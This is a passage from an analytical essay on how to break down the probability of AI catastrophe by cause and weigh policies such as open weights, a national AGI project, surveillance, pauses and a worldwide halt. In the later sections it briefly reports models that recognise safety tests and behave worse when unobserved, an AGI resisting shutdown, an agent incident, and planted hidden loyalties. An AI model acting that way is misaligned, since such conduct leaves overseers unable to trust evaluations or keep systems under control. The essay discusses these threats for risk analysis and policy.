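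### Someone with a much lower total

Cara puts the probability of catastrophe at only 5%, but she divides it among the causes in the same proportions as Ann: 3.5 percentage points for misalignment and 0.5 for each of the others. The supervised project would lower her total to 3.5%, and the open developers would raise it to 5.8%. On risk alone she sides with Ann against Ben, though both of their totals are four times hers.

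| | Total now | Supervised project | Open developers | Safer policy, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20% | 14% | 23.3% | Project, 9.3 points |
| Ben | 20% | 27% | 16.5% | Open developers, 10.5 points |
| Cara | 5% | 3.5% | 5.8% | Project, 2.3 points |

Ann and Cara would rank any two policies the same way by risk. Each component of Cara's risk is a quarter of Ann's, so her remaining risk is a quarter of Ann's under every policy. The ranking by risk therefore depends on the proportions of the components, not on their total.

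The total matters when one policy has larger drawbacks than the other. Suppose the project would reduce competition and delay useful products, and that these losses are as bad as 5 extra points of catastrophe risk. Ann would still choose the project over the open developers, since it lowers the risk by 9.3 points on her estimates. Cara would switch to the open developers, because on hers it lowers the risk by only 2.3. A low total is therefore a good reason to reject a policy with large drawbacks, but it doesn't show which of two policies with equal drawbacks is safer.

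### When the split drops out

If a policy has the same multiplier for every cause, the formula becomes much simpler:

R(a) = Σ p(i) × m(a) = m(a) × Σ p(i) = m(a) × P(doom)

If a policy would cut every component of the risk by the same proportion, the total probability is enough to work out the reduction. For example, if international inspections would cut every component by a quarter, Ann's and Ben's estimates would both fall from 20% to 15%, even though they fear different things. Cara's would fall from 5% to 3.75%.

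Even when policies multiply every risk by the same factor, the total doesn't help to rank them. Anyone with a total above zero, whether 1% or 90%, should think a multiplier of 0.75 is safer than one of 0.9. But the total does determine how large a policy's drawbacks can be before it stops being worthwhile. The inspections lower Ann's and Ben's totals by 5 points each and Cara's by 1.25. If the drawbacks of inspections are as bad as 3 points of added risk, Ann and Ben should support them and Cara should not.

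Real policies are unlikely to have exactly uniform multipliers, but they can come close enough. For a given total, the remaining risk always lies between the total times the smallest multiplier and the total times the largest. The most that the split can matter is therefore

P(doom) × (largest multiplier − smallest multiplier)

Someone with a 20% headline probability could expect anything from 10% to 40% after the supervised project began, depending on the split. That range is 20 × (2 − 0.5) = 30 points wide. With the rough multipliers from the expert study, the range is 20 × (0.61 − 0.42), or about 4 points.

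Applying those multipliers to Ann's and Ben's estimates, with the structural failure multiplier used for competitive dynamics, would reduce Ann's total to 10.6% and Ben's to 11.1%. Both would probably support the whole package, but if the government could fund only half of it, they would disagree about which half.

The case for using p(doom) as a practical guide depends on real policies being more like this package than like the supervised project. Its defenders can also point out that if every multiplier is lower under one policy than under another, the first policy is safer however someone divides the total.

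### The most that removing one cause can save

A policy that acts on only one cause can lower the total by at most that cause's component. If researchers solved alignment completely, Ann's total would fall from 20% to 6%, but Ben's would fall only to 18%, because misalignment accounts for just 2 of his 20 percentage points.

A measure that modestly reduces a large component of the risk can therefore lower the total more than one that eliminates a small component. Independent audits that cut the risk of power concentration by a quarter would lower Ben's total by 2.5 points, more than a complete solution to alignment would.

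The ceiling also lets us infer part of someone's split. A person at 20% who believes that solving alignment would remove most of the danger must think that misalignment accounts for more than 10 of the 20 percentage points. If they also say that misuse is the most likely cause, their views contradict each other.

The ceiling applies to components, not to every event that contributes to a catastrophe. Better security against theft, for example, would prevent some cases of misuse and some of misalignment. An estimate of its value should use a multiplier below 1 for each cause, and the ceiling is the sum of the two components.

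### When removing one cause exposes another

Removing one cause of catastrophe can reduce the total risk by less than the risk that cause poses alone, because another cause might have brought about a catastrophe anyway. Suppose two independent causes would each have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 if the other did not exist. The chance of avoiding both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, so the total risk is 75%. A policy that removes one cause leaves the 50% risk from the other, so the total falls by only 25 percentage points.

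The world can turn out in four equally likely ways:

- Neither cause would lead to catastrophe.
- Only the first cause would.
- Only the second would.
- Both would, so whichever comes first gets the blame.

A policy that removes the first cause prevents a catastrophe only in cases where that cause would have acted alone, because if both would have acted, the second would still cause one.

Each cause therefore has a component of 37.5 percentage points: 25 from worlds where it acts alone and 12.5 from worlds where both would have acted but it came first. Removing one cause reduces its component to zero and raises the other's from 37.5 to 50. The remaining cause's multiplier in the formula is therefore about 1.33, even though the policy does nothing to that cause directly.

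Engineers and medical researchers know this as the problem of competing risks. A patient cured of cancer can still die of heart disease. *Multi-stage models for the failure of complex systems* (2018) gives the general rule for a system that can fail by several routes. The probabilities of surviving each route multiply:

S(t) = S₁(t) × S₂(t) × … × Sₙ(t)

The probability of catastrophe by time *t* is 1 − S(t), where S(t) is the chance that the system is still working at that time. Each cause has a hazard, which is the rate at which it causes failure among systems that have survived so far. Unlike probabilities of catastrophe, hazards add across causes. If two equal causes together give a 75% probability of catastrophe, removing one halves the total hazard at every moment but reduces the probability by only a third, to 50%.

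At lower totals, competing risks hardly matter. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) considers planners who must keep a system's overall chance of failure below a limit, which they do by adding up the chances of each kind of failure. The sum is exact only if no two kinds ever occur together. If they are independent, a sum of 1% corresponds to a true chance of about 0.99%. In the worst case, the failures always occur together, and four chances of 5% add up to 20% when the true chance is 5%.

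Ann and Ben's components already exclude overlaps, but their choices would be the same if the numbers in their table were instead the separate chances of four independent causes. Ann's present total would then be 19.1% and Ben's would be 18.7%. Ann's total would fall to 13.4% under the supervised project and rise to 22.2% under the open developers. Ben's would rise to 25.5% under the supervised project and fall to 15.5% under the open developers. All of these totals are slightly lower than the original ones.

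When the total probability of catastrophe is high, removing one cause may barely lower it. Someone who thinks misalignment alone has a 95% chance of causing catastrophe, and everything else has an independent 10% chance, has a total of 95.5%. Eliminating everything else would lower that by only half a point, to 95%. If alignment were already solved, eliminating the same 10% risk would lower the total by the full 10 points. With two independent 50% causes, removing the first lowers the total by 25 points and removing the second lowers it by 50. A very pessimistic person therefore has reason to see measures against different causes as parts of one plan, because each becomes more valuable when the others succeed.

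*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example that most people find odd. Humanity faces two independent catastrophes and has a 4% chance of surviving one and a 40% chance of surviving the other. It can raise the 4% to 9% or the 40% to 80%. Raising the 4% is better, because the chance of surviving both is then 9% × 40% = 3.6%, compared with 4% × 80% = 3.2%. Since the two chances are multiplied, only the ratio of each increase matters, and going from 4% to 9% more than doubles the chance while going from 40% to 80% exactly doubles it.

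For a fixed budget, the best plan depends on the chance of surviving each risk divided by how much the money can improve that chance. Risks with a low ratio should get more money. Elga and colleagues tested whether people do this by asking 783 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent disasters. The participants rightly gave more to disasters on which money had more effect, but they spread the money more evenly than they should have and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. Further experiments brought the total to 2,072 participants and found the same pattern, even when the instructions emphasised the chances of survival.

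The participants were online volunteers making hypothetical choices, so the result may not carry over to officials or AI researchers. Still, it suggests some suspicion of the instinct to do a little of everything. Ben would be following that instinct if he split his effort equally among the four causes when one of them accounts for half of his risk.

The four causes of AI catastrophe aren't independent either, since misuse can enable misalignment, as Grey and Segerie note. If two causes tend to occur together, perhaps because weak governments make both more likely, removing one reduces the total even less. For example, if two causes each have a 50% probability and always occur together, the total is 50%, and removing one leaves it unchanged. But if one cause works only by setting off the other, stopping the first is enough to stop both. Anyone who uses the formula for a large change has to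 ask what would have happened next and adjust the other multipliers to match.

### The same split with different multipliers

Ann and Ben agree about what each policy would do and disagree about where the danger lies. The reverse also happens.

Dora has the same components as Ann, 14, 2, 2 and 2. She agrees with Ann about the open developers, but she thinks a single supervised project would make misalignment more likely, because its staff would work in secret, outside researchers couldn't examine its models, and nobody would want to tell the minister in charge that the flagship system had to be scrapped. She puts the project's multiplier for misalignment at 1.5 instead of 0.5, so her total for the project is 21 + 1 + 4 + 2 = 28%. She therefore prefers the open developers, at 23.3%, as Ben does, though she doesn't share his fears.

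Someone with Ann's split should choose the project if the multiplier is below about 1.16 and the open developers if it is above. We can't tell from Ann's headline probability or her split whether the true multiplier is above or below that threshold.

Disagreements about a pause often have this form. A commenter on the essay *Doom as a bad method not a utopia* expected that unusually thoughtful policies might halve the risk, but thought that attempts at a pause make it more likely that an organisation less responsible than today's leading AI companies will develop superintelligence. *We're not ready* expresses worry in its title, but it also describes one kind of pause as bad, and labels this a guess.

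The commenter's word "attempts" matters because people can campaign for a pause but can't choose one. Suppose a successful pause would halve the total risk, and a failed attempt would raise it by a fifth because only careful companies would slow down. If the attempt has a 40% chance of success, it multiplies the expected risk by 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.92, which lowers it. If the chance is 20%, the multiplier is 1.06, and the attempt raises the expected risk. Two people could agree on the total, the split, and the effects of success and failure, and still take opposite sides because one thinks the attempt is more likely to succeed.

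Greenblatt (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI takeover in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. He ranks five plans by how much institutional support they need. His estimate of takeover risk depends on the plan, rising from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. Although he expects Plan A to leave the least risk, he recommends concentrating on Plans C and D, which need much less support and depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

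Ann and Ben could make progress by looking for evidence about causes, such as how often models pursue aims nobody gave them, or how easily an executive could give a model a hidden loyalty. That evidence wouldn't help Ann and Dora, who would do better to study how secret state projects have handled bad news, and whether outsiders who can inspect a model find faults that its developers missed.

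## Measures that lower one risk and raise another

The example of Ann and Ben assumed that the supervised project would multiply the risk from power concentration by 2. Nobody has measured such a multiplier for a real policy. But AI policy researchers keep finding measures that reduce one danger and increase another, and in a few cases there is some evidence about how much.

RAND, an American research organisation, has looked at this problem from the side of national security. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of mental tasks. He listed five problems, drawing on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. He doesn't use the four components, but each problem lies close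 to one of them:

| Problem | What might happen | Closest component |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | One country suddenly gains a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves its enemy unable to strike back | Power concentration |
| Systemic shifts | Armed forces adopt AGI at scale and upset the balance of power between countries | Structural failure |
| Empowered nonexperts | AGI acts as a "malicious mentor" that explains how to develop dangerous weapons | Misuse |
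| Artificial entities | An AGI slips out of human control and resists attempts to turn it off | Misalignment |
| Instability | Countries racing for AGI misjudge one another and start a war | Structural failure |

NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarizes a talk in which Mitre warned that progress on one of the five problems could unintentionally make another worse.

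In the video that RAND published with the testimony, Mitre tells the American government to look for possible pathways to a wonder weapon. Finding one first would protect the country from a rival that had one. But he warns that countries will act on what they believe about each other's abilities, so an American search that China noticed could give China a reason to arm faster or strike early.

Adoption creates a similar conflict. Mitre notes that in military history, the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than inventing it. A country that follows this lesson will spread AGI to as many people and systems as it can, which gives more people the chance to misuse it and gives a misaligned system more to take over. Some of his advice has no obvious drawback of this kind. Planning for a loss of control, or for China getting ahead, would help in either emergency without making the other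 more likely.

### Releasing open weights

When a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can keep that model to themselves. This makes it harder for a small group to have AI that nobody else can match, which is one of the routes to a coup that Forethought describes. Publishing the weights also makes misuse easier, because the developer's safeguards and customer checks no longer apply. A company can publish a closed model later, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

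The programmer antirez believes AI may soon be very dangerous, yet he calls open weights the mildest of its risks. He thinks the first serious accident will probably happen inside a leading AI company, while its staff or a few outsiders with early access are testing a new model. The Hugging Face break-in, which began in one of OpenAI's internal tests, fits this pattern. But his argument is about accidents and misaligned systems, so it doesn't cover a terrorist who waits for a model with open weights that he can download and use.

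In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Dario Amodei says that Anthropic has run a classifier since mid-2025, a separate program that detects and blocks answers that would help someone make a biological weapon. For some models, it accounts for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. Amodei worries that competitors will drop their classifiers to save money. Someone running a downloaded model can also leave the classifier out.

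The laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gives some idea of how much this matters, because its participants, like users of an open model, faced no biology filters. The trial estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a task. Anthropic's measurements from the same period were higher, and Amodei says that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The trial's interval includes a doubling but not a tripling. Neither estimate is a multiplier for the whole misuse component, which also depends on how many people want to attack and whether anyone stops them.

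Nobody has run a comparable experiment on the benefit of open weights or estimated how much less likely a coup becomes when a model is public. People who rely on measured effects will therefore tend to count the harms of releasing a model and overlook the protection it offers.

Releasing a model openly could raise or lower the risk from misalignment. Outside researchers can look for faults that the developer missed. Some people also hope that many AI systems in many hands would keep one another in check, as people do. Amodei doubts it, because AI companies share training methods that could fail in the same way everywhere, and all the systems might derive from a few base models. If a thousand companies ran copies of one open model, every copy would have the same faults. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, adds that people's ability to keep one another in check depends on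 limits that AI systems don't have. A person can be in only one place at a time, eventually dies, and has to persuade others, who may refuse.

### Merging frontier work into one national project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AGI before China does. Other people like the idea because, like Ann, they think a project without domestic rivals could take the time to be careful. These purposes conflict, since a project founded to beat China has a reason to hurry.

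In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought tentatively concluded that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It found the effects on security and on the race with China unclear. A single project could spend more on guarding its models, but it would also give foreign spies one obvious target.

The original Manhattan Project offers evidence for both sides. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on details of the bomb despite wartime secrecy, so putting the work under one government did not keep its secrets safe. Yet the people who ran the project did not use their monopoly to seize power, and in 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission. A bomb is of little use for governing a country, though, and the project needed well over 100,000 workers. A project whose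 AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials would give its leaders a far more useful tool for controlling a country and leave fewer people able to refuse to cooperate.

Supporters can answer that the project would be temporary, and that its leaders would share control once the danger had passed. But the leaders would have to give up control when they had the most to lose by doing so. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay, also doubts that this would work. It credits America's survival as a free country to checks and balances, since not all its presidents were saints or geniuses. It compares centralising AI for good ends to the bloody revolutions that often lead to authoritarian regimes, and calls for the distribution of AI power to be built into the technology from the start.

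Distributing the technology brings back the problem of many developers racing. Mowshowitz weighs one dominant AI actor against many in an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, aptly titled *Pick Your Poison*. His review of Amodei's essay also points out that if a system could take over the world, anyone who controlled it could too. A single project that solved alignment would therefore remove the risk of the AI taking over, but not the risk of its controllers doing so.

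### Monitoring people to prevent misuse

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has not yet drawn one that destroys civilisation by default, but he thinks it might. He imagines a history of "easy nukes", in which anyone could make a nuclear explosive from easily available materials. Police mostly act after a crime, which would be too late, so governments would have to stop almost every attempt in advance. Bostrom describes an extreme way to do this, a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones and software screens the recordings for suspicious behaviour.

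A mass surveillance system would lower the risk of catastrophe from misuse if AI ever made engineered pandemics as easy to make as the homemade nuclear bombs Bostrom imagines. It would also give whoever ran it a record of every private conversation. Bostrom acknowledges this, and says that building the machinery for totalitarian rule creates a risk even if nobody means to use it that way.

Amodei thinks AI makes surveillance more dangerous because a government could record conversations on every street corner, then use AI to transcribe them and work out how loyal each citizen was. He thinks the recording would probably not violate the US Constitution, since the rules date from a time when nobody could have sorted through so much speech. China already uses AI surveillance, including in its repression of the Uyghurs. The evidence that surveillance helps rulers is therefore much stronger than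 the evidence that it would stop a biological attack. When Amodei wrote, people had used AI models in attacks, but not in biological ones.

Governments can also monitor materials instead of people. Companies that make DNA to order could check each order for dangerous sequences, and Amodei wants the law to require this. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that included genetic code from the 1918 flu virus. Screening would reduce misuse a little whether or not the attacker used AI, and a list of DNA orders would barely help a dictator find dissidents.

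### Slowing down alone

If the United States and its allies slow down and China does not, their companies gain time to work on misalignment, but China may take the lead and use it to dominate other countries. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes this objection in its title. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", because nobody explains how a small advantage in models turns into military domination. The objection also assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on America's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones. They follow partly by distillation (training a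 model on the outputs of a better one) and partly by copying methods that American companies have shown to work. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and the gap might even widen. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it. These are one analyst's estimates, but if they are roughly right, slowing down alone raises the risk from a Chinese takeover by much less than Leavy's title implies.

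### Amodei's five risks

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026, and it deals with most of these conflicts at once. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. They act ten times for every one action anyone else can take. He then lists what a national security adviser should worry about:

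| Risk | Main defences | Conflict he names |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: the country has hostile aims of its own | Train models to have good values, look inside them for hidden faults, publish problems, pass transparency laws | Taking time over safety may let authoritarian countries catch up |
| Misuse for destruction: terrorists hire its people | Block dangerous answers, pass narrow laws, develop vaccines and better air purification | Overreacting could lead to a surveillance state |
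| Misuse for seizing power: a dictator or company controls it | Deny China advanced chips, arm democracies with AI, outlaw the worst abuses | Democracies could turn the same tools on their own citizens |
| Economic disruption: it does everybody's job | Collect better data, tax the winners, encourage philanthropy | Public anger could make the other risks harder to handle |
| Indirect effects: science moves too fast for society | Use trustworthy AI to anticipate problems | None |

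The first three risks correspond closely to misalignment, misuse and power concentration. The fourth overlaps with gradual disempowerment, since Amodei fears that democracy will weaken once the economy no longer needs most people. The defence against the fifth relies on AI to warn people about AI, so it works only if the first risk, misalignment, has been dealt with.

Dario Amodei's hardest conflict to resolve is over arming democracies with AI. He thinks only AI can defend a country against AI, so he wants democratic governments to have it. But he ranks those governments second on his list of potential abusers, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies like his own. Laws and customs normally prevent an army from acting against its own citizens, but he says AI could get around them because so few people are needed to operate it.

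Amodei proposes that democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This rule would ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, but would allow autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy under close supervision, because democracies may need them. The rule's weak point is enforcement, since the government that has to obey it also has the weapons, and Amodei says that existing safeguards are eroding in some democracies.

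Power concentration, one of the four components, includes both a Chinese world dictatorship and an American coup. Arming democracies probably makes the first less likely and the second more likely, and a single multiplier for the component would hide these opposite effects. Two people could therefore report the same total and the same four components but disagree about whether to arm the American government, because one fears a dictator abroad and the other fears one at home.

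Although safety and speed conflict, Amodei thinks one measure helps with both. If democratic countries refuse to sell China advanced chips and the machines that make them, they gain a lead of a few years, which they can use to build AI more carefully. He doesn't expect the lead to last longer, because China will eventually make its own chips and machines.

In a paper on American and Chinese AI in 2028, Anthropic made the related argument that a commanding lead by democracies would avoid a destabilising neck-and-neck race. Bauschard asks how China would react to such an American lead, and Mitre's warning about instability suggests that a country about to fall permanently behind may decide to act first. Mowshowitz supports the chip controls but thinks Amodei's adversarial tone makes a good outcome less likely. The dispute is about whether a close race or a large lead is more dangerous, and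 there is no precedent with AI to settle it.

In January, Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He said that if one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and if every democracy held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw a path only to a "slight moderation", which would use up the lead that chip controls would create.

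### Mowshowitz's criticism

Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter about AI, liked much of the essay but objected most to its treatment of people who are more worried than Amodei. Amodei says that pessimists assume an AI will pursue only one narrow goal, whereas real models have a mixture of humanlike motives. Mowshowitz calls this description a straw man. He replies that power is useful for almost any goal or combination of goals, so a system with a hundred aims has as much reason to seek it as a system with one. If Mowshowitz is right, Amodei underestimates the risk from misalignment and is willing to sacrifice too much to stay ahead of China.

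He also thinks Amodei's scenario ends too early. He expects an AI country of geniuses to work on better AI, not stay at the same level for years while governments adjust. Humanity would then soon pass the point of no return, and winning the race would mostly determine who loses control first.

Amodei wants governments to intervene "as surgically as possible", because heavy rules provoke a backlash and often fail. Mowshowitz agrees, provided the interventions still do enough. But he says Anthropic has used this argument against rules that were already narrow, including SB 1047, a California safety bill from 2024. He reads Amodei's essay as a commitment to keep racing.

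Mowshowitz is less worried than Amodei about how soon powerful AI will arrive. He put the chance of Amodei's "powerful AI" arriving by the end of 2027 below 10%, while Amodei thought it could be only one or two years away. They differ on policy because they expect different things to happen once such a system exists. A single estimate of total risk would have combined this difference with the one about timing, and the two partly cancel.

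### Why Amodei changed his mind about pace

Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown and gave two reasons. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because companies were using it to build the next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement. He had mentioned this process in January, but he now said it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. Mowshowitz had accused him of neglecting much the same point.

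His other reason was the Hugging Face incident. The damage was small, but he thinks a swarm of agents with the same aims and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models then could not deceive anyone effectively or act on their own. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do go wrong in ways researchers can learn from. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could therefore greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

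His argument changes two inputs to the formula. Recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face incident make the misalignment component larger, and the better research opportunities lower the multiplier that a slowdown applies to it. His opinion of the Chinese government did not change. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he still insisted a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States, and still wanted chip controls and stronger protection against model theft. He could explain himself without announcing a new p(doom), and readers would have learned very little from a new figure without these reasons.

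Some critics accepted the reasons for slowing AI development but worried about who would control the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down together would lower the risk of misalignment, but it could also preserve their lead over everyone else and so raise the risk of concentrated power. Amodei's plan partly guards against this by putting outside evaluators inside the companies and seeking government support where coordination would be legally difficult.

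The governments were less receptive. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Each side treated a safety measure as a competitive move, as Mitre's account of instability would predict. The governments did later set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

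In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a "fixed, random probability of disaster", because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. That is a reason to do as Yudkowsky does, though the two agree on very little else, and ask for the probability under each policy.

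In the same essay, Amodei admits a side effect of Anthropic's strategy. The company tries to set an example that competitors will copy, which he calls a "Race to the Top". The example works better if Anthropic is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up everyone else. As evidence that the strategy works, he says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He doesn't estimate how much Anthropic has accelerated the field, so readers can't tell whether the strategy has reduced the total risk.

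### Measures that help against both coups and takeover

Some measures avoid these conflicts. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, argues that transparency, information security and audits for hidden loyalties make both a coup and an AI takeover less likely.

An auditor looking for hidden loyalties checks whether a model is concealing an aim, and the method is much the same whether an executive planted the aim or it arose by accident in training. Amodei hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will find such aims, and Anthropic already uses it when auditing new models for deception and power-seeking. Looking inside a model matters because its behaviour can mislead. In some of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. When researchers altered another model's internal state so that it no longer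 believed anyone was evaluating it, it behaved worse. A model with a planted loyalty could likewise recognise an ordinary test and behave well enough to pass it.

Transparency helps with both dangers because each grows when only a few people know what a system can do. If a company has to report its models' capabilities, legislators can see that an executive has access to something nobody else has, and outside researchers can see that a model has begun to deceive its users. Evaluators with employee-level access could check for both, provided their jobs don't depend on the executive.

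Information security makes it harder for people to steal a model and for a model to copy itself to computers outside the company. It can also stop an executive from secretly tampering with training, if the rules require several people to approve a change and keep a record of it.

Security and transparency can conflict, because the easiest way to protect a secret is to tell fewer people, which also helps anyone plotting to misuse the model. How a company secures its models therefore matters as much as how strictly it does so. It could let only a handful of people copy the weights while letting hundreds of staff and outside auditors read the instructions and data it used to train the model.

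## When the total is enough

Audits for hidden loyalties lower the risk of both a coup and an AI takeover, so people can support them without agreeing on which they fear more. If most safety measures lowered several risks at once, it would hardly matter how a headline probability divides among its causes. The division may also seem unimportant to someone whose total is tiny or close to 100%, to someone who uses "catastrophe" to mean only AI takeover, or to a finance minister who wants to know only how much to spend.

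### Very low and very high totals

Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% should expect even a perfect policy to reduce it by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the policy's drawbacks are as bad as adding 1 percentage point of risk, they should oppose it, no matter how the 0.1% breaks down.

A low total probability of catastrophe limits how much a policy can reduce the risk, but not how much it can increase it. Someone who puts the total at 0.1% might think that a crash programme to beat China would raise it to 3%. They would then have good reason to oppose the programme, but nobody could tell this from the 0.1% alone.

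In a LessWrong discussion, Liron Shapira defended asking his *Doom Debates* guests for their p(doom) as a rough signal of concern. He conceded that if most people's answers fell between 10 and 90%, arguing over 30% or 70% would waste time. But more than a third of his guests either give a figure far outside that range or get stuck on whether such a probability makes sense. He thinks the answer carries about one bit of information but is still a useful place to start. His best example is a debate between Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against building superintelligence, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House. Shapira found their disagreement much clearer once Tegmark had said more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%.

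Two people that far apart will disagree about almost any costly safety measure, so Shapira is right that the number explains much of their disagreement. It explains much less about Hinton, Amodei and Buterin, whose estimates all fall within the range where he agrees that the number is not very informative.

A total near 100% rules out continuing as we are if some alternative offers better odds, but it doesn't identify that alternative. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty. Someone else who puts the total at 95% might expect governments to cheat on a treaty, and prefer one supervised project that could at least proceed slowly. The philosopher William MacAskill worries about people who give up. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he imagines readers of the book deciding that a ban lasting decades will never happen and that working on the problem is therefore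 pointless. He thinks gloomy messages about climate change have already had this effect.

### A worldwide halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supports a worldwide halt on progress towards superintelligence, which its researchers expect to lower nearly every risk from AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their main reason is misalignment, since they think humanity could probably survive the other dangers. But they also expect a halt to reduce misuse, mass unemployment and the chance of war between countries that fear each other's AI, so they invite people who don't worry about misalignment to support it too.

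Scher and colleagues base part of their case on the total probability alone. They say no government should accept a chance of extinction of around 10%, which is what many experts estimate. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions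 against countries that refused to join or broke the rules, and could go as far as disrupting their projects.

The coalition would also ban research into better training methods. Such research has cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring it.

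If this halt multiplied every component by a similar factor, the split would drop out of the decision, as it does for any policy with a uniform multiplier. MIRI's own ratings suggest that it would not. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four possible futures:

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
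| Worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US government races to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue much as today | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Compared with letting companies continue, a halt lowers three of the risks but leaves the last, which is closest to power concentration, at the same level. The ratings are the judgement of two researchers who favour a halt, and the scale has only three levels, so a halt could be somewhat better or worse on this risk even though both policies are rated "Mid". But even these researchers don't claim here that a halt helps much with it.

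Critics think it would make this risk worse. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably raise the chance of permanent global tyranny, which is also an existential catastrophe. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more sympathetic to restraint, since the concentrated supply chain for AI chips gives governments a way to hold development back. But it warns that many forms of international restraint would concentrate power, especially those that let safety research continue and allow development to resume later. The MIRI plan has both features. The plan also suggests that the halt might end with a single, globally monitored project, which would reopen the question of who controls the best AI.

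Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers, but they reply that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology in the world. A halt would leave time to decide how to govern that technology. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism.

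The nuclear comparison works fairly well for chips, which are expensive and come from few suppliers, but less well for research, because people can develop an idea without a factory that inspectors could visit. How much policing a halt needs therefore depends on how well the research ban holds. If methods kept improving at the historical rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to one chip in about two and a half years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues say that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them might be impossible and would be morally undesirable anyway.

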